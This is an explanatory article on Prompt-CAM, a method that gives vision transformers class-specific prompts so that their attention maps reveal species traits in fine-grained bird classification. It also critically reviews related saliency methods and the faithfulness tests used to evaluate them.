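# Wei-Lun Chao and Prompt-CAM: interpretable fine-grained analysis with vision transformers

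## The problem Prompt-CAM addresses and the people behind it

Prompt-CAM, short for Prompt Class Attention Map, is a method for getting an image-recognition model to show which visible features separate one category from others that look much like it. Researchers at Ohio State University and four other universities, who work mostly with images of animals, published it in 2025. One of their recurring examples is the red-winged blackbird, which field guides identify by the red patch on its wing. A biologist who trains a model to recognise the bird would like the model to highlight that patch. People usually look for a model's evidence by laying a heatmap over the photograph, but according to Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-CAM*, this usually produces a coarse blur over the whole bird. The blur shows where the bird is but does little to show what makes it a red-winged blackbird.

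Fine-grained classification means sorting images into categories of the same general kind that differ only in small ways, such as species of bird, breeds of dog or models of car. CUB-200-2011, the bird dataset used in many of the Prompt-CAM experiments, has 200 species and about 30 training photographs of each. Some species are easy to identify, but a western gull looks so much like a herring, California, ring-billed or glaucous-winged gull that an observer has to check several small features at once. A visible local feature that helps to distinguish a category is called a trait. The red patch on a blackbird's wing is a trait, but the wing itself is only a body part, since every bird has wings.

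### Patches, heads and the [CLS] token

Prompt-CAM works with vision transformers (ViTs), image models that cut a picture into square patches and relate them to one another. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel picture cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length), adds a code for the patch's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

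Inside each layer the vectors exchange information by a calculation called attention. The model derives three things from every vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares one vector's query with the keys of all the others, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a query, and softmax is the function that makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. An attention head is one such computation with its own learned settings. A layer runs several heads in parallel, twelve of them in the model that Chowdhury and colleagues use most. Put one head's weights back on the grid of patches and you have an attention map, a picture of how much each patch contributed to the mix.

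Because no single patch represents the whole image, a standard ViT adds an extra vector, the [CLS] token (for "classification"). This token starts with no information from the image and gathers it from the patches layer by layer. The model uses the token's final output as a summary of the image to predict a category.

ViTs learn from huge image collections, so researchers with only a few thousand bird photographs adapt a ViT that has already been trained, called the backbone. Chowdhury and colleagues use three: DINO and DINOv2, which learned from images without human labels, and BioCLIP, which learned from pictures of organisms paired with text. They keep each backbone frozen, so training on the birds changes none of its weights. The simplest way to use a frozen backbone is linear probing, which trains only a linear classifier on top. The classifier learns a weight vector $w_c$ for each species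 $c$, computes the score $w_c^\top x$ from the [CLS] output $x$, and predicts the species with the highest score. Chowdhury and colleagues use linear probing as the baseline for their own model.

### Why the heatmap covers the whole bird

A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions that supposedly matter for a prediction. The best-known family began in 2016 with the class activation map (CAM), which its inventors built for convolutional networks, the kind of image model that dominated before ViTs. A layer of such a network produces a set of feature maps, each a coarse grid recording how strongly some visual pattern shows up at each place. CAM adds these grids together, giving more weight to the ones that count towards the class:

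$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k\right).$$

Here $A_k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $\alpha_k^c$ is its importance for class $c$, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The original method read the importance weights directly off the classifier, which worked only for networks with a particular final stage. Grad-CAM, its successor, gets them from gradients. It asks how much the class score $y^c$ would move if the values in a feature map moved a little, and averages the answer over the $Z$ positions in the grid:

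$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k^{ij}}.$$

That change made CAM a practical tool for explaining ordinary networks after training, as Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues recount in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026).

Grad-CAM misses the red patch because its formula includes only one class, according to *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper that shares seven of its eight authors with Prompt-CAM. The paper's example is the blue grosbeak, which has the same blue body as the grandala and differs from it mainly in the colour of the wings. The blue body raises the score for both species, so Grad-CAM highlights it for both, and the two heatmaps come out nearly identical. When Grad-CAM is applied to the last layer before a linear classifier, its importance weights are the classifier's own weights, up to a constant, and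 these are similar for species that look alike. The map therefore shows what counts towards grosbeak, but the biologist wanted to know why the bird is a grosbeak and not a grandala.

Zhang and colleagues fix this in Finer-CAM by taking the gradient of a difference, $y^c - \gamma y^d$, where $d$ is a similar species and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Features that the two species share largely cancel, so the wings stand out. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is the same as Grad-CAM. Finer-CAM doesn't change the model, which weakens the case for redesigning models because of the whole-bird blur. At least part of the blur comes from taking the gradient of one species' score without comparing it to another's.

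A second difficulty is that ViTs have no feature maps of the sort Grad-CAM expects, so whoever applies it must choose a substitute. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six candidates within a single transformer layer, each of which gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning. They also found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or something close to it to ViTs, most of which lack a full description of how this was done. Two heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore come from different methods. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that CAM was not made for ViTs, but say that variants that were, such as attention rollout (which combines the attention weights of successive layers), only mildly reduce the blur.

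### Why [CLS] attention finds wings and not red patches

A ViT already computes attention maps, which can be inspected instead of a CAM heatmap. The [CLS] token's maps are much sharper than a typical CAM, and different attention heads highlight different regions inside the object, often recognisable parts such as the head, wings or tail.

The [CLS] token's attention heads focus on the same regions for every species. Chowdhury and colleagues show the [CLS] maps of a linear-probing model for a yellow-headed blackbird and a Scott's oriole. In both, the heads focus on parts such as the tail, head, back and legs, with one head on the surroundings. Two birds are a small sample, but part of the result follows from how linear probing works. The [CLS] token enters the model as the same vector for every species. The model distinguishes between species only after the last layer, when the classifier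 multiplies the token's final output by its 200 weight vectors. Each photograph therefore has only one set of [CLS] maps, so a reader can't compare a blackbird map with a cowbird map for the same photograph. Training the classifier can't change this, because the backbone that computes the attention is frozen.

Traits are usually found on heads, wings and tails, so these maps narrow the search, but they don't show which parts matter for which species. Prompt-CAM gives each class its own input vector, so the same photograph yields a separate set of attention maps for each species.

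Another worry applies to all attention maps, including Prompt-CAM's. Attention weights record how information moves between vectors, but Eshghi and colleagues point out that this does not by itself show which patches decided the outcome. A patch can receive a large weight and still matter little. Wall and colleagues also note that by the later layers, repeated attention has mixed information from all over the image into each patch's vector, so a high weight at the wing's position may partly reflect other parts of the image. How much it does depends on the backbone, which is one reason to build on models like DINO, whose features stay unusually well localised.

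### Post hoc explanation and interpretability by design

Chowdhury and colleagues divide methods for understanding image models into two groups, explainable and interpretable. Explainable methods leave the network unchanged and derive a saliency map or mask from it. Interpretable methods use networks, and often training procedures, designed so that the network's inner workings show how the model reaches a prediction. Since the two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday English, "post hoc explanation" and "interpretability by design" are clearer names. CAM, Grad-CAM and Finer-CAM are post hoc methods.

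The standard example of interpretability by design is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns a set of prototypes, stored features typical of each class, and classifies a new image by comparing parts of it with them. Its explanation has the form "this part of the photograph resembles that prototype". The model computes its score from these resemblances, so the explanation shows part of how it made the prediction. A post hoc heatmap is calculated afterwards and can misrepresent that process. TesNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoConcepts develop the same idea as ProtoPNet.

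Chowdhury and colleagues say that these models need substantial changes to the backbone and more complicated training, which takes longer for every new dataset. They place Prompt-CAM in the by-design group but claim that it avoids most of these drawbacks because it leaves the backbone untouched.

That claim makes the label slightly odd. The backbone, which does most of the processing, is a large network that other people trained with no thought of explaining it. Chowdhury and colleagues design only the last step for interpretability, where class-specific vectors draw on the finished patch features. Other researchers classify the method in different ways. *CARE* (2026), which builds on Prompt-CAM, treats it as intrinsically interpretable, while Eshghi and colleagues list it among the CAM-style methods for transformers. Both classifications are defensible, because "by design" describes only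 Prompt-CAM's final layer.

Neither kind of method guarantees that a biologist will find a trait. Photographs of ducks often contain water, so a classifier can learn to use the water, and a faithful explanation of that classifier would highlight it. We therefore need separate evidence that a map reflects the model and that it shows something true about the animal.

### The authors and the Imageomics Institute

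Thirteen people wrote the Prompt-CAM paper. Arpita Chowdhury is the first author and Wei-Lun (Harry) Chao is the last, which in computer science is usually the senior researcher's position. Eight of them, including Chowdhury and Chao, listed Ohio State as their affiliation. The others were at Virginia Tech, Princeton, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Chao submitted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 16 January 2025 with the subtitle "A Simpler Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Analysis". "Simpler" meant simpler than INTR, an earlier model by some of the same researchers. Dipanjyoti Paul, the first author of the INTR paper, is the second author of this one. A revision on 7 April changed the subtitle to "Making Vision Transformers Interpretable for Fine-Grained Analysis", and the team published the final version that June in the proceedings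 of CVPR, one of the main computer-vision conferences.

The biology comes from the Imageomics Institute, which partly funded the work. Imageomics, a name chosen to echo genomics, is the use of machine learning to extract biological traits from images of organisms. The US National Science Foundation gave Ohio State $15 million in 2021 to lead the institute and establish the field. Ohio State University's *TDAI faculty lead new NSF institute to establish field of imageomics* (2021) includes a sample research question about which subtle features distinguish closely related species of fish, and why. Prompt-CAM addressed roughly the same problem three years later, using vision transformers. The announcement also names six of the paper's authors: Tanya Berger-Wolf as principal investigator, Anuj Karpatne and Charles Stewart as co-investigators, and Chao, Yu Su and Daniel Rubenstein as senior personnel.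 Rubenstein works in ecology and evolutionary biology. Institute members also built BioCLIP, one of Prompt-CAM's three backbones, which won the best student paper award at CVPR in 2024.

Chao received his doctorate from the University of Southern California in 2018, then held a postdoctoral position at Cornell before joining Ohio State in 2019. Besides interpretability, he works on autonomous driving, healthcare and learning from scarce or messy data. He moved to Boston University in January 2026, according to its *New Faculty* notice, and is now an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering there. When Ohio State gave him an early-career award in 2025, he said of his students that "they are the ones who make the algorithms work", which is a good reason to credit the claims in these papers to their authors jointly.

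In the abstract for his October 2025 seminar on "Interpretable AI", in Georgia Tech's *School of CSE Seminar Series* (2025), Chao argues for explanations that "serve scientists’ and practitioners’ needs rather than merely optimizing proxy metrics". The evidence for his views on interpretability is that abstract and his research papers, not statements about AI risk or governance. His remark about proxy metrics sets a demanding standard for his own group's work. A common way to score a heatmap is to hide or restore the highlighted pixels and record how the model's confidence changes, and a good score does not establish that a biologist would learn anything from the picture. Chowdhury and colleagues report such scores for Prompt-CAM, but they also asked people which expert-identified traits they could find in the maps.

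## How Prompt-CAM works and the case for interpretability by design

Linear probing brings in the species only after the last layer, whereas Prompt-CAM brings them in earlier, as inputs. For a dataset with $C$ classes, Chowdhury and colleagues add $C$ learned vectors to the ViT's input, one for each class. Each of these class-specific prompts collects information from the patches by attention, just as the [CLS] token does. If $z_c$ is the final output of the prompt for class $c$, the score of that class is

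$$s[c] = w^\top z_c,$$

and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The vector $w$ has no subscript because all the classes share it, and most of the argument for the method rests on that detail.

Training uses the standard cross-entropy loss,

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s[y])}{\sum_c \exp(s[c])},$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so lowering the loss means raising the correct species' score relative to the others. Training changes only the prompts and $w$. It needs no labels for wings or beaks, only the name of the species in each photograph.

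### Shallow and Deep

In the simplest version, Prompt-CAM-Shallow, the class prompts enter at the first layer and pass through the whole network. Chowdhury and colleagues see two problems with this. The patch vectors in early layers contain little information that distinguishes species, so the prompts pick up noise. Each prompt also has to find the traits of its class and help adapt the backbone to a new task at the same time.

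Prompt-CAM-Deep adds a new set of $C$ prompts at every layer and discards their outputs at every layer except the last. The last layer's prompts are class-specific and produce the scores. The earlier prompts can affect the scores only indirectly, through the patches that attend to them. Chowdhury and colleagues call these earlier prompts class-agnostic because they don't belong to any particular class. The backbone's weights stay frozen, but the earlier prompts still change the patch features.

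Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the range from Deep to Shallow, letting the class prompts reach the last layer only, then the last two, and so on down to the first. Their supplement shows that as the prompts reach more layers, accuracy falls and attention spreads. The attention maps come from a single photograph of a red-winged blackbird. They highlight the red wing patch when the class prompts reach one layer, much of the bird at six to eight layers, and scattered irrelevant regions at ten or eleven, where the model gets the species wrong. The experiment supports Deep over Shallow, but it doesn't show which of the two problems caused the decline, because each layer opened to the class prompts also loses its class-agnostic ones.

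### What came from Visual Prompt Tuning and INTR

Most of Prompt-CAM's mechanism comes from *Visual Prompt Tuning* (VPT) by Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022). People adapt language models by putting extra material in front of the input, and VPT applies this idea to frozen ViTs by adding learned vectors. It also has a shallow and a deep version. The deep version beat full retraining of the network on 20 of 24 image tasks. Across five fine-grained datasets, Jia and colleagues report an average accuracy of 89.1% for the deep version, 88.5% for full retraining, and 79.3% for training only a linear classifier.

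The prompts in VPT have no assigned meaning. An engineer picks a convenient number of them, such as 50, and the model still predicts from the [CLS] output. Prompt-CAM uses one prompt per class and predicts from the prompts' outputs. Someone who already has VPT running can make this change in a few lines of code.

The scoring rule comes from INTR (Interpretable Transformer), which Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis* (2024). INTR also has one learned query per class and one shared vector for scoring. Its queries sit in a decoder, a second stack of layers that reads the image features produced by an encoder. The whole model starts from DETR, an object detection network, and Paul and colleagues trained all of it for each dataset. Prompt-CAM drops the decoder and puts the class vectors into the ViT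 itself, so it can use backbones like DINO without retraining them. Chowdhury and colleagues say Prompt-CAM's maps are cleaner and sharper than INTR's, and they credit the better backbones.

### From attention heads to traits

To find the traits of a species, a user chooses photographs that the model classifies correctly and looks at the last-layer attention of that species' prompt. A model with twelve attention heads produces twelve maps per photograph. Chowdhury and colleagues keep them separate instead of averaging them, because one head may attend to the breast and another to the face. When the model misclassifies a photograph, the user can compare the maps for the true species with those for the predicted one and look for a trait that is hidden or badly lit.

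Twelve maps are a lot to look through, and some contribute little. Chowdhury and colleagues rank them with a greedy procedure. Starting from a correct prediction, they "blur" one head by replacing its map for the true species with uniform weights, so that each of the $M$ patches gets $1/M$. They recompute the species' score, restore the head, and do the same for each of the other heads. The head whose blurring leaves the highest score matters least, so they blur it permanently. They repeat the search among the remaining heads until blurring any one of them would change the prediction.

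For most species in CUB, about four heads are critical. The predicted probability for the yellow-breasted chat stays high until eight heads are removed, and the two most important of the remaining four cover its yellow breast and lower belly. For the cardinal, the two most important heads cover the black marking on its face and its red belly.

The main paper calls the remaining traits sufficient for the classification, while the supplement calls them "necessary and sufficient". They are sufficient only in a limited sense. The prediction stays the same with the other heads blurred, but each blurred head still passes on the average of all the patches, which may include the bird's overall colour and the reeds behind it.

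Necessity is harder to defend. Suppose two heads both detect the red wing patch, and either one is enough to keep blackbird as the top-scoring class. The procedure blurs one and then can't blur the other without changing the answer, so the second head looks necessary, even though the intact model could lose either one alone and give the same answer. The stopping rule guarantees only that each unblurred head is needed once the rest have been blurred. Removing heads in a different order could leave a different set. Twelve heads have only 4,096 subsets, so one could check them all for a given photograph.

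The procedure also doesn't identify which trait each attention head responds to. When a head's map is centred on a bird's breast, the model could be using the breast's colour, streaking or outline, and a person looking at the map names the trait "yellow".

### Why all the classes share one vector

A map is worth reading only if the model needed it to get the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that ordinary classifiers can do without meaningful attention and that Prompt-CAM can't. They strip the last layer down to a single attention head with nothing after it. Let $v_j$ be the value vector of patch $j$, the content that attention mixes. An ordinary ViT classifier then predicts

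$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_j \alpha^\star[j]\,(w_c^\top v_j),$$

where $\alpha^\star$ is the attention of the [CLS] token and each class has its own weight vector $w_c$. This is equation 6 in their paper. Equation 7 is the Prompt-CAM version:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_j \alpha^c[j]\,(w^\top v_j).$$

The subscript $c$ has moved from the weight vector to the attention.

For example, suppose a photograph has just two patches, and the backbone has encoded the same summary of the whole bird in both. In the ordinary classifier, the blackbird's weight vector might give that summary a score of 4 and the cowbird's a score of 1. Attention weights add up to one, so the scores are 4 and 1 however the model divides its attention between the patches. The model therefore predicts blackbird with a probability of about 0.95, whatever its attention map looks like.

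Under the shared vector the same photograph produces a tie. If $w^\top v$ is 4 for both patches, every class scores 4. To separate the species, the patches must differ and the prompts must attend to them differently. So let one patch show the red on the wing, with $w^\top v = 4$, and the other the black back, with $w^\top v = 1$. The blackbird prompt puts 0.9 of its attention on the red patch and 0.1 on the back, while the cowbird prompt does the reverse:

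$$s[\text{blackbird}] = 0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 1 = 3.7$$
$$s[\text{cowbird}] = 0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.3$$

The blackbird's probability is $1/(1+e^{-2.4})$, or about 0.92, and this time the model got there because the two prompts attended to different places.

Paul and colleagues, who first made this argument for INTR, describe the two factors separately. The number $w^\top v_j$ is the same for every class and measures how much patch $j$ adds to a class's score per unit of attention. The attention $\alpha^c[j]$ differs between classes, so a class scores higher when its prompt attends more to patches with a large $w^\top v_j$.

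They also built a version of INTR with a separate weight vector for each class, to see whether the attention would get worse. In their maps for one bird, the green violetear, the shared-vector model's heads differ more from one another and are more consistent across photographs. This comparison is the most direct evidence for the argument, but it was made by eye on a single species. Chowdhury and colleagues report no equivalent comparison for Prompt-CAM.

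### Where the derivation falls short of the real layer

The objections below come from working through the algebra, not from experiments. They show how the argument could fail but don't establish that it does.

Even in the stripped-down layer, the prompts for different species can attend to different patches without attending to traits. Attention depends on a patch's key, and a key can hold information about the whole picture. For example, a patch of sky worth 4 could have a key that encodes the species in the photograph. The correct species' prompt would match that key and attend to the sky, the other prompts would not, and the correct species would get the highest score. The maps would differ between species, as the argument requires, but the correct species' map would highlight the sky instead of a trait.

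A milder version of this is quite plausible, because the patches have mixed so much by the last layer. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, found that patches in ViTs trained as classifiers develop class-specific content that depends on attention and context. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) also describes earlier work by Darcet and colleagues, who found artifacts in the attention maps of both supervised and self-supervised ViTs and removed them by adding extra input vectors, called registers.

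The full layer opens more routes. A residual connection adds each vector's input back to its output, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the sum. Write $p_c$ for the class prompt and $u_c$ for what it gathered by attention. Leaving out the normalisation steps, the score becomes

$$s[c] = w^\top p_c + w^\top u_c + w^\top \mathrm{MLP}(p_c + u_c).$$

Equation 7 keeps only the middle term. The first term does little harm because it adds the same amount to a species' score for every photograph. The last term is a problem because the MLP is nonlinear, so two prompts that gathered the same information can still get different scores, and the difference can change with the photograph. The prompt then partly acts as the separate weight vector $w_c$ that the design was supposed to remove. It is unclear how strong this effect can be, because the MLP is frozen and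 training can adjust only its input.

Chowdhury and colleagues also assume, for brevity, that the prompts don't attend to one another, but in the real layer they do. On CUB, with 196 patches, each prompt divides its attention among 397 vectors, of which 200 are prompts and one is the [CLS] token. A map drawn over the patches doesn't show how much attention went elsewhere. Two species could therefore have identical-looking maps but different scores, if one species' prompt attends mostly to the patches and the other's attends mostly to the prompts. So the tie in the two-patch example holds only in the simplified layer.

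### Whether attention explains a prediction

Natural language processing researchers had already argued about this for several years. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested text models with a simple attention layer. One model classified a film review as negative with most of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave practically the same prediction. Across their datasets, attention also agreed only modestly with gradient-based measures of word importance, with average rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement.

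Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a model learns its attention together with everything else, so we learn little by swapping in weights it would never have produced. They also argued that the existence of another set of weights shows only that attention is one of several possible explanations. They proposed a more basic check, which is to train the model with uniform attention and see whether it gets worse. On a news dataset, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that attention isn't an explanation there because the model doesn't need it. On hospital notes about diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

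Paul and colleagues answered the sceptics with the shared-vector argument, that changing INTR's attention would notably alter its predictions. The blurring results for Prompt-CAM only partly support this. If about four heads are critical for a typical CUB species, the maps of the other eight can be flattened without changing the prediction, much as Jain and Wallace found with text. A biologist should therefore give little weight to a map that the blurring procedure discards, even if it looks sharp.

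Wiegreffe and Pinter's check would also measure the gap in the derivation. If Prompt-CAM were trained with every class's attention held uniform, all 200 species would tie under equation 7, and accuracy on CUB would be about 0.5%. Accuracy much above that would show that information reaches the scores through routes the equation omits. Chowdhury and colleagues blur attention heads only after training, and only for the true class.

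Later work on ViTs raises two complaints about attention maps. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* objects that ordinary maps ignore the model's task, and scales them by each patch's relevance to the prediction. Prompt-CAM largely avoids this problem because its class prompts learn from the task. The other complaint, which *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes to Chefer and colleagues, is that attention scores come from queries and keys alone and leave out the rest of the calculation. This applies to Prompt-CAM's maps, which show $\alpha^c[j]$ without $w^\top v_j$. In the two-patch example, the cowbird's map gives the black back nine times as much attention as the red patch, but the patches contribute 0.9 and 0.4 to its score. Paul and colleagues reply that a class can win only if its attention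 is on valuable patches, so the winner's map is a fair guide. This argument is reasonable for the winning species but much weaker for the others.

### Rudin's case and the price in accuracy

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) makes the best-known general argument for interpretability by design. Cynthia Rudin, who co-developed ProtoPNet, was writing mainly about courts and hospitals. She argues that a post hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, we could throw the model away and keep the explanation. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

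Rudin also criticizes saliency maps. In her example, a photograph of a husky produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Researchers who show only the map for the correct label hide this problem. Prompt-CAM does well on this point because it produces a map for every class, and Chowdhury and colleagues sometimes show the map for a rival class. It does less well on her other objection, that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell us what it does with that part. And since only Prompt-CAM's last layer is designed to be interpretable, the guarantee of faithfulness she claims for interpretable models applies to it only in part.

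Faithfulness matters to a biologist because she can usually name the bird already and wants the map from the model, even though misidentifying a cowbird has less serious consequences than an error in a criminal case.

Rudin disagrees with Chowdhury and colleagues about whether interpretability must reduce accuracy. She calls this a myth. Most of her evidence concerns structured data with meaningful variables, though she thinks some forms of interpretability are possible in computer vision without reducing accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a model's capacity must be constrained to make it suitable for fine-grained analysis, and that this "unavoidably" hurts classification. Without constraints, they say, a model will find shortcuts that help it classify but are useless for analysis. On CUB, Prompt-CAM is several percentage points less accurate than linear probing.

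The results from INTR are too mixed to show that interpretability "unavoidably" lowers accuracy. INTR was 12 points less accurate than ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on CUB, but 9.2 points more accurate on a dataset of fish. With a much larger encoder, it reached 83.2% on CUB, close to ResNet-50's 83.8%. These models differ in size and pre-training, so the figures don't isolate the effect of interpretability on accuracy, but they don't suggest a fixed loss either.

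On CUB with a standard ViT-Base, Prompt-CAM-Deep trains 2,400 prompts of 768 numbers each, about 1.8 million parameters in all, while linear probing trains roughly 154,000. Measured by trained parameters, Prompt-CAM has twelve times the capacity of linear probing, even though it is supposed to be the more constrained model. The constraint is on how information gets from the patches to the score, and its strength depends on how much information leaks through the residual connection and the MLP.

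## Tests against post hoc explanations and other interpretable models

If information can bypass Prompt-CAM's attention, we can't tell from algebra alone whether its maps show what the model relies on. Chowdhury and colleagues compared the maps with post hoc heatmaps by altering pixels, and with prototype models by asking people what they could see. They also measured how much accuracy the method loses.

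### Insertion and deletion scores on CUB

To compute a deletion score, a tester removes pixels from a photograph, starting with those a heatmap marks as most important, and records the model's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the heatmap highlights the pixels that most affect the model's prediction, confidence drops sharply early on and the area is small. For an insertion score, the tester starts with a blank or blurred picture and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

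Suppose a model's confidence that a photograph shows a cardinal is 0.9, and removing a fifth of the pixels at a time lowers it to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. The deletion score is about 0.18. With a poor heatmap, the confidence might fall to 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, for a score of 0.64.

Chowdhury and colleagues ran both tests on CUB with a DINO backbone:

| Map | Model it explains | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
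|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-CAM | Prompt-CAM | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Layer-CAM | Linear probing | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM | Linear probing | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Eigen-CAM | Linear probing | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Prompt-CAM outperforms Eigen-CAM and Layer-CAM on both tests. Eigen-CAM is a weak baseline because it finds the main pattern in the feature maps regardless of which class they support. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately, comes much closer to Prompt-CAM's results.

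The problem with this comparison is that the model changes along with the heatmap, as the second column shows. If the model's confidence in the cardinal example were halved at every step, the deletion score would drop from 0.18 to 0.09, even though the heatmap would be no better. Low confidence can't explain Prompt-CAM's whole lead, because it would also have lowered the insertion score. But a model that depends on a few patches will gain confidence quickly when they appear and lose it quickly when they are removed. Such a model would do well on both tests with any heatmap that highlighted those patches, possibly including Grad-CAM's.

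Grad-CAM's deletion score on CUB depends heavily on the model it is applied to. The score is 0.16 in the table above and 0.17 in *CARE*, where Ruibo Wen, Hang Shao and Yiming Lei applied Grad-CAM to a linear classifier on DINOv2. In the Finer-CAM paper, Zhang and colleagues report 0.024, using a classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. That classifier identifies only 58.4% of CUB photographs correctly. Its Grad-CAM score is much better than Prompt-CAM's 0.09, but the two scores come from different models, so they are not a fair comparison of the methods.

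A cleaner test would compute Grad-CAM on Prompt-CAM's own class score, so that both maps explain the same model. Removing pixels in random order would also give a useful baseline. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a deletion score of 0.486 for Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, barely better than the 0.498 for random order (lower is better). Attention rollout did far better, at 0.221 against 0.480 for random order. Chowdhury and colleagues report neither check in the January 2025 version.

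### What replaces a deleted pixel

A deletion test has to fill in the pixels it deletes, because the model expects a value at every pixel. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, changing only the fill. They tried noise, a single colour, local averages and several others. The methods' deletion ranking changed with the fill for both a convolutional network and a ViT. They also proved that the best methods depend on the fill even for a linear model. Integrated Gradients is among the best possible methods if the fill is zero, but other methods are best if it is uniform noise.

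Insertion rankings were steadier because 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike the model's normal input, such as a few patches of bird on a field of noise. This is worrying because a method can score well by quickly making the picture look normal again.

Chowdhury and colleagues don't specify, in the January 2025 version or the CVPR supplement, what they replaced deleted pixels with or how they turned twelve attention maps into one ranking of pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recommends blocking a ViT's attention to the deleted patches, so that they don't need to be replaced. This would suit Prompt-CAM well because its maps consist of patches.

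The two scores can also disagree. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of eleven methods for a ViT on ImageNet, at 0.525, but its deletion score of 0.138 is twice that of the best method, Guided Integrated Gradients, at 0.068. This can happen if, for example, a cardinal's red belly and black face are each enough to identify it. A map of the belly alone then does well on insertion but badly on deletion, because the face remains after the belly is removed.

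Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that tests closely related to these two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that choosing a test is a substantive decision about what an explanation should show. Prompt-CAM led on both tests, which counts in its favour. But a method can also target good scores directly, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does by optimising its heatmaps for the insertion and deletion curves.

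Wen and colleagues' results agree with the original table, at least on deletion. Using 50 steps and a DINOv2 backbone, they found that Prompt-CAM's deletion score on CUB was slightly better than their own method's 0.16, which was itself better than Grad-CAM's 0.17 and the 0.28 of both Layer-CAM and attention rollout. But they also computed the post hoc maps on a linear-probing classifier, so their comparison has the same flaw.

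### Finer-CAM as a post hoc rival

Chowdhury and colleagues chose baselines that explain one class at a time or ignore class. Finer-CAM, which appeared at the same conference as Prompt-CAM and compares similar classes, is a harder test of the claim that post hoc maps miss traits.

The user needs a reference class but no photograph of it, because the classifier already has weights for every species. By default, Zhang and colleagues compare the bird with its three most similar classes and average the resulting importance weights, with the comparison strength $\gamma$ set to 0.6. The highlighted region depends on the reference class. For an Andean siskin, ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the yellow neck and chest, but similar species also have yellow there. Comparing the siskin with three of these species in turn moves the highlight to the wing, the head and the back.

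To measure the improvement, they introduced a score called relative confidence drop. The tester masks the top few per cent of pixels and computes

$$\mathrm{RD} = (p^c - p^c_\star) - (p^d - p^d_\star),$$

where $p^c$ and $p^d$ are the model's confidence in the true species and its most similar rival, and a star marks the values after masking. If masking a blue grosbeak's wings lowers "grosbeak" from 0.7 to 0.3 and raises "grandala" from 0.2 to 0.5, the relative drop is 0.7.

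With 5% of pixels masked, Finer-CAM raised Grad-CAM's relative drop from 0.101 to 0.112 on CUB and from 0.174 to 0.192 on Birds-525, a larger bird dataset. The gains were small but consistent across the CAM methods tested. They are also partly expected by design, because Finer-CAM selects pixels that favour one species over its rivals, and the score is higher when a method finds such pixels. A poorly chosen reference can remove the gain. On Birds-525, comparing with the model's second guess gave 0.198, while comparing with its fourth guess gave 0.174, the same as no comparison.

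On CUB, Finer-CAM's score for how much heat lies inside the bird's bounding box also rose, from 0.582 to 0.629. This is weak evidence that the heat marks particular traits, since a blur over the whole bird would score well too. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also points out that a map can be well localised and still unfaithful.

Finer-CAM and its baselines get nearly the same ordinary deletion scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that traits are so small that comparing the whole deletion curve is "meaningless". The objection has some merit, since most of the curve covers deletions made long after a trait such as the red patch has gone. But the Prompt-CAM paper, which shares an author, Chowdhury, with the Finer-CAM paper, treats a better deletion score as evidence of a stronger focus on traits. If the objection is right, it weakens that evidence too.

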